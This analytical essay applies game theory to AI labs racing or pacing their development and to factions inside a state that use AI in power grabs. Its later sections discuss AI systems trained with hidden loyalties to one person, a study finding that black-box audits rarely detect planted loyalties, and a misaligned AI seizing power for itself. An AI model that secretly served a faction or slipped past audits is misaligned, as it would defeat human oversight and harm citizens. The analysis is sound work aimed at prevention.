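Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces what a firm gives up by keeping to the threshold. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.3 would go from racing only to pacing only. A greater hazard also favours pacing. So does patience, if the hazard grows with the gap, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can race.

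The harm that rivals do to each other, β, appears only in the lower cutoff. When one firm's gain is almost entirely the other's loss, neither gains much if both race, so a small hazard is enough to make pacing possible. A higher β does not help rule out racing.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can change the size of the risk by how they build, and would probably object to the fixed g. A firm that moved researchers from capability to safety would raise g, which would benefit its rival too. A law could also slow the race directly. If the top speed were v instead of 1, both cutoffs would contain v − g in place of 1 − g. In this extension of the model, a speed limit of 0.75 would halve the cutoffs when g is 0.5, so a limit could help even if it were well above the speed of safety.

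### Which games these are

The three regimes look like the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and harmony, in that order, and the middle one fits best. Mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria there, and both firms prefer pacing. To see how well the others fit, suppose that each firm had to choose once between racing forever and pacing forever, starting level at the threshold with a constant hazard h. Fudenberg and Koh don't set out this game, but their profit function gives its payoffs, where r is the rate at which the firms discount the future:

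- R = 1/(r − g(α − β))
- T = 1/(r + h − α + βg)
- P = 1/(r + h − α + β)
- S = 1/(r + h + β − αg)

The table uses the same values as before, with r = 3.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if choices are fixed | Regime if firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both possible |
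| 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Stag hunt | Pacing only |

Where racing is the only equilibrium, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain nothing from a pact to slow down. The people who would want such a pact are not players in the game. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore any of the wider harm. A liability law that made them bear it could therefore turn this deadlock into a game in which both firms gain by slowing down together.

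With a hazard of 0.7, each firm would race if its rival never reacted, but restraint survives because the rival does react. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms earn more by pacing than by racing. The middle regime is thus a prisoner's dilemma that resembles a stag hunt because play is repeated.

The "pacing only" regime is not quite a harmony game either. If two firms are level and one slows down alone, the other takes over the frontier and exposes both to the same hazard, so the firm that slowed loses ground without becoming safer. Only a firm with a lead can make itself safer by slowing alone, and only until its rival catches up. Even in this regime, the firms do not pace if capability starts far above the threshold, because the leader would rather race on than wait for safety.

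The model also has no permanent winner. The follower keeps earning something and can always speed up again. The loser of a contest for lock-in could do neither, so the threat that sustains pacing would be gone.

### When a leader slows first

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is relevant to companies that pause alone. A leader is at the safety threshold with a small lead, and the effective hazard is 0.9, a level at which both equilibria are possible. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.345 for each unit it currently earns. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, they are worth 0.340. If the rival stops alongside it, they are worth 0.370 according to Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, though the two do not report this figure themselves.

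The leader therefore loses 0.005 by slowing down if its rival keeps racing and gains 0.025 if its rival stops. It should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to stop. The threshold is low because a leader who slows loses only its lead and can then race again on level terms. A firm that is level or behind can't test its rival this way because it has no lead to give up.

### Progress that rivals can't see

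Firms use their best models internally for some time before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag, L, before a new capability becomes visible to a rival, earns profits or creates danger. A firm that cheats on a pacing arrangement races unseen for that long and builds a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival then races too, but the lead remains.

With a constant hazard, the cheater's payoff is a weighted average of T and P in the table above, and the weight on T grows with the lag L. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing can be an equilibrium only if L is below about 0.20, roughly the time a firm would take to raise its profits by half if it raced against a paused rival. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61, enough time for that firm to more than triple its profits. Below the lower hazard cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, and above the upper one it can be an equilibrium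 however long the lag. Mutual racing is an equilibrium for every positive lag, even at hazards where pacing is the only equilibrium when there is no lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms admit an "embedded evaluator", an outside body that follows their internal research. Anthropic let the nonprofit METR examine internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals could not have learned this from product launches.

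Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about one another's capabilities makes teams more reckless. In their model, each team chooses once how much care to take, so it can use the information only to judge how much care it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use information to respond to cheating, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the race is to its end.

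### Players who copied their rivals' risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The experiment recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covered 338 of them. They played in pairs, each representing a company. In each round a player moved one step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2. A winner who had developed unsafely in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower if they had sometimes developed safely.

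Each single round is a deadlock, as an earlier section showed, and mutual safety is the better outcome once total risk exceeds about 13 percent. If each player had to be always safe or always unsafe, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma at risks from about 13 to 51.5 percent, a stag hunt from 51.5 to 92 percent, and harmony above that. The stag hunt's belief threshold is 0.68 in the 60 percent version and 0.03 in the 90 percent version.

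Players' choices changed little with the maximum risk. They chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, or that a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would predict unsafe choices.

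The rival's previous move did predict unsafe play. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round, after controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. This looks like the behaviour of people in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who match what they see. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading the result as cause and effect.

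The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis included the player's first move. In the simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. The stakes were also only a few pounds. And only a winner could suffer the setback, so the game represents a company that ruins itself rather than one that ruins everybody.

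A pledge to be safe most of the time also leaves room for a small violation that decides the race. A player who makes one unsafe move and is safe from then on beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Over nine rounds, even in the 90 percent version, that player accepts a 10 percent risk of losing everything to win the whole prize instead of half.

### One trustworthy rival or four

A firm may also have more rivals than either of the two great powers does. Suppose it is in a stag hunt with a belief threshold of two-thirds, and that one racing rival would spoil restraint as thoroughly as several. If the firm has one rival and thinks that rival 90 percent likely to hold back, it should hold back too. If it has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 65.6 percent, just below the threshold. The firm would need to be about 90.4 percent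 sure of each of them, or 95.6 percent sure of each if it had nine.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from a model in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more. If the prize is near and cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, two developers drift into unsafe work when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, even though both would be better off working safely. With more developers, the upper end of this range rises, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who ignores safety and wins.

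The calculation assumes that the four firms decide independently, which may not be true. If the same law holds all four back and is 90 percent likely to work, the chance that all of them comply is 90 percent rather than 66. A law can therefore give each firm more confidence that the others will comply, as well as punish violations, even if each firm is only as trustworthy as before.

### What the companies did in 2026

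In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which the leader can slow down because it has a lead to give up, and it suggests that Anthropic would race if its rivals did. A later Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a promise the company would never have to keep. A firm with stag hunt preferences would make that offer, but so would one that expected the condition to fail.

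In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). This describes a fear of slowing alone, but doesn't show whether the companies would also be tempted to keep going if their rivals slowed.

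Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Three heads of rival laboratories agreed the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right". On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors could shorten the lag before a rival learns of cheating, but only if their findings reach the rival. An accord that nobody can enforce does not change T or P.

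Two months later the companies asked for further measures. On 30 November Amodei's second essay called for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep AI under human control. Axios noted that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

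Firms in a deadlock would not ask for rules that slowed them all, so if the requests are sincere, the firms are not in a deadlock. The requests are consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a firm in either game would gain from a law that bound its rivals.

A firm's conduct is better evidence than its essays, and Anthropic has delayed its own work several times. It put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

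A costly signal, though, is one that a racer would refuse to send. Stronger security protects a company's lead from thieves, so a firm that meant to win would also want it. Outsiders also can't check the original date, although Tech Trenches concedes that something probably moved, since the delay appeared in the prospectus and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret, but the delay didn't frighten investors. METR's estimate also fits poorly with the idea of pacing, because a company whose progress has doubled in speed has not obviously slowed down to let safety keep up.

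Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary and not a strong source. If this is right, Google didn't follow Anthropic's lead. A company would have behaved that way whether it was tempted by the prize or merely distrusted the others.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a slower race that somebody still wins, which leaves much of the prize in place. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example for the industry, and that this induces others to race too, although Amodei admits that a company could set the example from second place.

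The companies may also no longer find pacing easy. Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If they are right, capability already exceeds the safety threshold, and whether a leading company would wait for safety to catch up depends on the size of the gap.

### Antitrust law

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that Amodei's essay was an offer to slow down, that his rivals accepted it in their public replies, and that the resulting agreement is illegal and would give paying customers less for their money. They accept that each company may slow its own work, but their complaint, as quoted by Huamani, objects to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual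 accountability".

On that reading, the law lets a firm hold back alone and receive S, the lower payoff for restraint, but forbids it to make the agreement with rivals that would protect it and give it R. Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them.

Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and shared warnings about threats lawful, because courts weigh their benefits against their harms. Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, also think safety work needs no antitrust exemption. But Vinson & Elkins considers a pact between rivals to slow down close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. The White House accord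 gave the companies no immunity, and in mid-November the case was still before the court.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause related work too. The scheme can rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor they all accept, or law. Agreements among rivals, including an agreement to obey the same auditor, carry the antitrust risk. A legal requirement would avoid most of it.

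Fudenberg and Koh's result also offers a way around the antitrust problem. The firms in their model limit their pace without any agreement, because each expects the other to respond if it doesn't. American courts have generally not treated parallel conduct as a violation without an agreement behind it. A company can publish its progress and admit evaluators on its own, so rivals learn what they need to know without anyone making a promise. The plaintiffs' theory threatens even this, though, because it counts a public endorsement of a rival's restraint as a promise.

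Their suspicion has some economic basis. In the model, firms slow down only because of the hazard, since development is free and advancing together raises both their profits. Real training runs are very expensive, so rivals might welcome an agreement to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe. A court can't easily tell whether a company wants to reduce the danger or save money, and it may want to do both.

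### Whom pacing would protect

Critics make a related charge about legislation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of assessments and audits while startups and the makers of small custom models can't. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a startup that makes AI video tools, said that the incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He added that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

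The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. An audit takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, so an audit requirement that covered small developers would favour large ones. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would restrict the few companies that build them, while a startup building on older models would lose nothing and might even catch up. Advocates of safety rules reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is an argument for extending the rules to the firms Sacks wants to spare.

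Rules that drove out smaller competitors, as the critics fear, would make a slowdown more stable, because two firms can trust each other to hold back more easily than five can. But those rules would also leave fewer companies able to catch one that broke away, and a lead that nobody can close is one way lock-in might begin.

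## Rival factions within one state

A company with a lead in AI that nobody can close might become a rival to the government that regulates it, as might an army command or one wing of a ruling party. A head of government could also turn the state's AI systems against the people he is supposed to share power with. Unlike rival states, these factions are subject to courts and police whose job is to punish anyone who grabs power. But that protection depends on people who can refuse to join a plot, and AI could take over their work.

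### What a plotter would no longer need

A coup normally takes many accomplices, any of whom may refuse, reveal the plot or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group do without them. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who trains AI systems could make them secretly advance one person's interests while seeming to serve everybody. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan better than everyone else. Presidents and generals are well placed to decide whom military systems obey, while the leaders of an AI company have the best chance of hiding a loyalty in a system or keeping it from others.

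A company's leaders might also gain this kind of power without meaning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governments that come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, until political power has moved to whoever controls the systems. Nobody in this scenario decides to seize power, so a two-move game describes it badly.

Seizing power does not always make control permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts that concentrated power will lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Dictators are usually removed by their own side. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and insiders had removed 205 of them in coups. His colleague Jack Paine cites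 a lower figure, 35 percent, but it is the share of authoritarian regime collapses since 1945 that came through a coup, and a coup often replaces the ruler while the regime survives. Obedient AI guards would remove most of this check on rulers.

### Seizing power or sharing it

Suppose two factions share control of a state. Each can keep sharing power, which corresponds to restraint, or try to seize it, which corresponds to racing. Temptation is then the gain from trying to seize power when the other faction would keep sharing it, and fear is the gain from trying when the other is about to do the same.

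A small model, adapted from the treatment of first-strike advantages in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), produces all three games. Control of the state is worth 100, and the factions split it evenly while they share power. A faction that strikes alone has the advantage of surprise, and if both strike, each has an even chance of winning. Fighting destroys part of the state's value, the winner takes the rest, and the loser gets nothing.

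| First striker's chance of winning | Destroyed if one strikes | Destroyed if both strike | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 48 | 50 | 40 | 32 | Stag hunt |
| 65% | 20% | 20% | 52 | 50 | 40 | 28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 65% | 20% | 60% | 52 | 50 | 20 | 28 | Chicken |
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 57 | 50 | 47.5 | 38 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the stag hunt row, neither faction would break a peace it trusted, because shared rule is worth 50 and a coup 48. But if the other faction strikes, a faction that waits gets 32 and one that also strikes gets 40. The belief threshold is 80 percent, so a faction will keep the peace only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other isn't plotting. It is hard to be that sure when plots are made in secret.

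If surprise added five more percentage points to a coup's chance of success, this game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Greater ambition would have the same effect. If a faction with a 60 percent chance of success valued undivided rule at 110 instead of 100, a coup would be worth 52.8 to it, and it would strike even a partner it trusted completely. The chicken row describes a country with two armed camps, where one side's coup might succeed fairly cleanly but two at once would mean civil war, so each faction would rather submit to the other's coup than fight.

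In the last row, surprise gives the same advantage as in the first, but the coup does little damage. A takeover can be quieter when no soldiers have to be persuaded or fought. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the state's value, a coup tempts a faction only when its chance of winning is above 62.5 percent. If fighting would destroy a twentieth, that threshold falls to about 53 percent. By making coups less destructive, AI could therefore turn a nervous peace into a prisoner's dilemma even if no faction became more ambitious.

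One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters may overlook how very easily a misaligned AI could take power for itself, since they would have to trust it to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If plotters in the last row thought there was a 20 percent chance of this, they would need about a 66 percent chance of winning. But the risk deters only plotters who believe in it, and people who are about to entrust a coup to AI probably don't.

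### Uganda, the Politburo and the Wagner mutiny

Fear seems to have driven much of Uganda's 1966 crisis, which Paine uses as an example of a ruler pushing dangerous partners out of government because he fears a coup. After independence, the prime minister, Milton Obote, shared power with the president, Edward Mutesa, who was also king of Buganda, the country's largest kingdom. In early 1966, parliament voted for an inquiry into claims that Obote and an army officer, Idi Amin, had profited from smuggled gold. Mutesa asked foreign diplomats about military help, which he said was a precaution. Obote had five ministers arrested at a cabinet meeting, suspended the constitution and removed Mutesa. In May, Amin's troops stormed Mutesa's palace, and he fled to Britain.

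As in a stag hunt, what one side called a precaution looked like a plot to the other. But Obote then gave himself a much stronger presidency than he needed to protect himself from Mutesa, so he was probably tempted by power as well. The stronger presidency did not make him safer, because he now depended on Amin, who overthrew him in 1971, apparently expecting to be arrested.

The lure of sole power is easier to see in the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Lenin had recommended in a letter that the party remove Stalin as general secretary. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who wanted Stalin's help against Leon Trotsky, persuaded the Central Committee to keep him. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1929 drove out Bukharin too. He had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and his agent killed Trotsky in 1940. Among the losers,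 this comes close to a prisoner's dilemma. Each preferred destroying a colleague to sharing rule with him, but all of them would have done better by combining to keep the Politburo's power divided. The game doesn't describe Stalin, who got what he wanted and whose control of appointments throughout the party had always given him better odds than his rivals.

The clearest recent case of chicken is the June 2023 mutiny by the Wagner Group, a Russian private army. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow that shot down several aircraft on the way. Vladimir Putin called it treason. A battle for the capital would have been ruinous for both men, and both in effect backed down. Within a day, the Belarusian president had brokered a deal in which Prigozhin turned back and Putin dropped the charges. Two months later, Prigozhin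 died in a plane crash. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied.

In an ordinary game of chicken, a driver who swerves loses face but survives. If the Kremlin had Prigozhin killed after he called off his mutiny, as is widely suspected, he greatly overestimated how well yielding would turn out for him, and a faction that learned from his example would be slower to turn back. Chicken also doesn't explain the timing of the mutiny. The defence ministry had ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023, which would have left him without an army.

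### Why allies can restrain a dictator

Most dictators need partners and promise them a share of the spoils, but no court can force a dictator to keep that promise. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a ruler who cannot commit to leaving his loyal friends alone is in permanent danger of being overthrown, and that parties and elections can make his promises easier to believe.

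Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a ruler whose allies must each decide whether to stay loyal or join a challenger. They write that, over a range of offers from the challenger, this choice "resembles a multi-person Stag Hunt". An ally who rebels alone is punished, while one who stays loyal to a falling ruler loses everything. The rebellion is the stag, and allies who trust one another can restrain the ruler without rebelling, because he knows they could desert him together.

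Their payoffs also show how AI could weaken the threat. Let b be what the ruler pays a loyal ally, r the punishment for joining a revolt that fails, and n the share of allies who must desert for a revolt to succeed. Boix and Svolik assume that each ally has different private information about the challenger's offer, as in Carlsson and van Damme's global games. When those differences are small, the allies desert once the offer is worth more than n × (b + r).

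Suppose that b is 1, r is 2 and half the allies must desert to bring down a ruler. A ruler who keeps his promise is safe against any offer up to 1.5, while one who pays his allies nothing is safe only up to 1, so cheating is dangerous. Now suppose that AI systems do so much of the guarding and governing that nine-tenths of the allies must desert. A ruler who pays nothing is then safe up to 1.8, which makes him more secure than the honest ruler was before. If AI systems do enough that he needs no allies at all, desertion no longer threatens him.

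Svolik's article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) distinguishes contested dictatorships, where allies can still threaten a coup, from established ones, where the ruler has taken so much power that the threat is no longer credible. AI that kept enforcing a ruler's goals after his death could make an established dictatorship permanent.

Institutions help, but they can't replace the allies' threat of revolt. Regular meetings of a politburo or legislature let allies see what the ruler is taking, so they are less likely to revolt over a false suspicion. This may explain why 80 to 90 percent of dictatorships had at least one political party between 1950 and 1990. Mexico's ruling party survived for decades while every president left office after six years, and this turnover gave ambitious men a reason to wait their turn. But Boix and Svolik find that rulers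 abandon institutions when they gain power relative to their allies.

They test this with indirect measures of that balance, such as how heavily a country depends on a few exports and whether the Cold War had ended. Every regime in their data needed human soldiers and officials, so applying the result to a ruler who doesn't is an extrapolation, though their argument strongly suggests it would hold.

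### When one side is about to grow stronger

Prigozhin's deadline is an example of a commitment problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational rivals fight when fighting wastes things they could have divided. One of his answers was that they may have no way to bind themselves to a bargain. Powell worked out when this leads to violence, and applied the reasoning to coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising side would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining side would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising side is dominant.

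Suppose an army command and a president share a state worth 100 a year. If the army struck today, it would have a 60 percent chance of winning, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the state's value. A year from now, AI systems that answer to the president will run the security services, and the army's chance of winning will be 20 percent.

| | Army | President |
|---|---|---|
| Army strikes today | 48 | 32 |
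| Equal shares for good | 50 | 50 |
| Best the army can expect once the president has his systems | 36 | 64 |

Both prefer permanent equal shares to a coup today. But once the president has his systems, he could get 64 a year by fighting, so he won't settle for 50. Even if he gave the army the entire 100 this year, it would get 12 less in every later year than a coup now would have given it, and would be worse off overall within five of those years. In Powell's model, a sufficiently patient faction strikes whenever the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the state that survives a fight, is greater than the share destroyed. Here the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the share destroyed is 0.2.

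In this example the army strikes because it knows exactly what the president will do, so better information would not help. Powell makes a similar point about 1939, when Britain went to war with Hitler after becoming more certain of his aims. The commitment problem therefore differs from a stag hunt, where a faction strikes because it is unsure of the other and good evidence can calm it.

The speed of the shift affects whether a peaceful deal is possible. If the army values each year at nine-tenths of the one before, striking today is worth 480 in total and waiting is worth at most 424. If the same shift took four years, at ten points a year, the president could concede enough in the meantime to make waiting worth up to 580, so a peaceful deal would be possible. An army that valued each year at more than about 95 percent of the one before would still strike. Rapid progress in AI is therefore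 dangerous inside a state even if everyone knows who will benefit, and the prospect of permanent exclusion adds to the danger by giving factions a reason to value future years more highly.

A domestic power struggle can also prevent a settlement with a foreign state. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction can settle with a foreign state or fight it. Suppose the faction has an even chance of staying in office if it settles and a 90 percent chance if it wins a war, while whoever is out of office gets a fifth of the country's resources. The country has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. The country should then accept any settlement that gives it at least 48 percent. The faction will accept no less than 71 percent, but the foreign state will concede no more than 68 percent, so they fight. By the same reasoning, a government that expected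 victory in an AI race to keep it in office might reject a treaty that would benefit its country.

### Courts and constitutions

A constitution is meant to solve these problems by enforcement. If the courts could reliably punish whoever seized power, the president in the example would gain nothing by reneging and the army would gain nothing by striking, so the army wouldn't need to trust him. But a court ruling has force only if somebody carries it out in time.

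Attempts to seize power within a state depend heavily on the soldiers and police ordered to carry them out. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later and credited the quick end of the emergency to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police. Similarly, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed in August 1991 after an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. If the units sent to either building had been machines that obeyed only the plotters, the result would probably have been different, even under the same laws.

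One safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against helping with coups. Such a system could resist a coup better than a frightened conscript, since nobody can threaten its family. But soldiers decide individually whether to refuse, while thousands of copies of one system would refuse or obey together, and whoever can retrain that system controls all of them. Plotters also seldom admit that an order is illegal. Yoon claimed a constitutional power, and an AI system facing such a claim would have to judge it within minutes, when the court took months. Nobody has tested how AI systems would behave in a real constitutional crisis.

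### Audits for hidden loyalties

Where factions are in a stag hunt, each needs evidence that the other hasn't corrupted the systems they both rely on. Promises are of little use, as they are between states, because a plotter would make them too. Costly signals are better evidence, but as Fearon argues, those that show resolve can raise the danger of a fight. For example, a general who moves loyal troops into the capital to show that he would resist a coup also puts them in position to carry one out.

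Audits of AI systems would be better evidence if they reliably detected hidden loyalties. A faction that began by thinking a plot as likely as not would reach the 80 percent threshold in the stag hunt row after a clean audit only if the auditors would have caught at least three-quarters of hidden loyalties. Current methods fall well short of this. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only converse with a model rarely detected a planted loyalty, even when they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data did better. The study covered only small models and loyalties of one narrow kind.

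If the result holds for larger systems, auditors will need access to a developer's training records as well as its models' outputs. This is a problem when the leaders of an AI company are the faction under suspicion, because they hold those records. An auditor who answers only to the president would be no better, since the army would have to trust the president's account of the president's own systems. Every faction has to receive the findings at the same time. Audits for hidden loyalties also do nothing about a system that openly serves one office.

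### Dividing the systems and the computing

Divided control limits what factions can do rather than changing what they believe. A government could buy military AI from several developers, spread its computing power among agencies that answer to different people, and give courts and legislators capable AI systems of their own. The aim, in Boix and Svolik's terms, is that nobody holds enough power to rule without allies.

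Rulers have long tried something similar with armed forces, setting up presidential guards or militias to balance the regular army. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that these counterweights make coup attempts less likely to succeed. She also found that creating a new one can provoke an attempt, and that coups in countries with rival forces are more likely to turn into civil war. Both dangers fit the models above. A new counterweight is a sudden shift in power, so officers who are about to lose their advantage may strike before it is ready. Once two armed forces exist, a fight between them would do far more damage, so the factions' game becomes more like chicken.

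It is unclear how well this evidence applies to AI. Militias can't copy themselves or take over one another's weapons, whereas one faction's AI might quickly disable another's. If so, in a country with several military AI systems, striking first would give a faction a strong advantage, and several factions would be able to do it.

Joint control of a single system avoids some of this. If the most dangerous capabilities worked only with the consent of, say, the president, the legislature and a court, no faction alone could use them to strike first. But any of the three could block a legitimate use, such as defence against an attack, and a government under pressure would want an emergency exception, which is what would-be dictators usually ask for. Plotters might also evade the arrangement by using a secret system.

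The army and the president could agree to share control of the security systems before the systems were ready. The president would keep 50 a year, compared with 32 if the army struck, so he has a reason to accept while the army can still threaten him. If he thought he could finish the systems in secret, he would expect 64 and refuse.

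## Choosing a remedy when the game is uncertain

An army command may not know whether the president fears a coup or is waiting for a chance to rule alone. States and firms are often just as unsure of their rivals' motives, but they still have to choose a remedy. The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the remedy does in a game it doesn't suit.

### Each remedy in each game

In the running example, T, R, P and S are 80, 70, 60 and 40 in the prisoner's dilemma, 60, 70, 40 and 20 in the stag hunt, and 80, 70, 25 and 40 in chicken. The table gives the results for two rivals, A and B.

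| What changes | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 each | 40 each if they distrust each other | 58 each on average |
| Both face a certain penalty of 15 for racing | 70 each if each thinks the other at least 50% likely to hold back | 70 each, with a belief threshold of 17% instead of 67% | 70 each |
| Each comes to believe the other will hold back | 60 each | 70 each | 25 each if both act on the belief |
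| A binds itself to restraint | 40 for A, 80 for B | 70 each | 40 for A, 80 for B |
| A binds itself to race | 60 each | 40 each | 80 for A, 40 for B |
| A binds itself to copy B's move | 70 each | 70 each | 70 each |

The penalty helps in all three games, and in chicken it makes restraint the dominant move. In the prisoner's dilemma, as calculated earlier, it has to be larger if detection is unreliable or defeat is permanent. Unreliable detection matters less in chicken. If inspectors catch only half of all racers, the expected penalty of 7.5 would still reduce each side's chance of racing from 40 to 10 percent.

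Trust solves the stag hunt but does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. It can do harm in chicken, because two drivers who are each sure the other will swerve will crash.

If A binds itself to restraint in the stag hunt, B also holds back, because B only wanted to be sure of A. In the other two games, B takes advantage. If A binds itself to race, it wins at chicken, but in the stag hunt this commitment removes B's only reason to hold back. Even in chicken, the tactic depends on reading the rival correctly. Jervis (1988) observes in *War and Misperception* that two rational sides that control their own actions can avoid a collision as long as either can still back down. The danger is that one or both will commit irrevocably because of a mistaken belief about the other.

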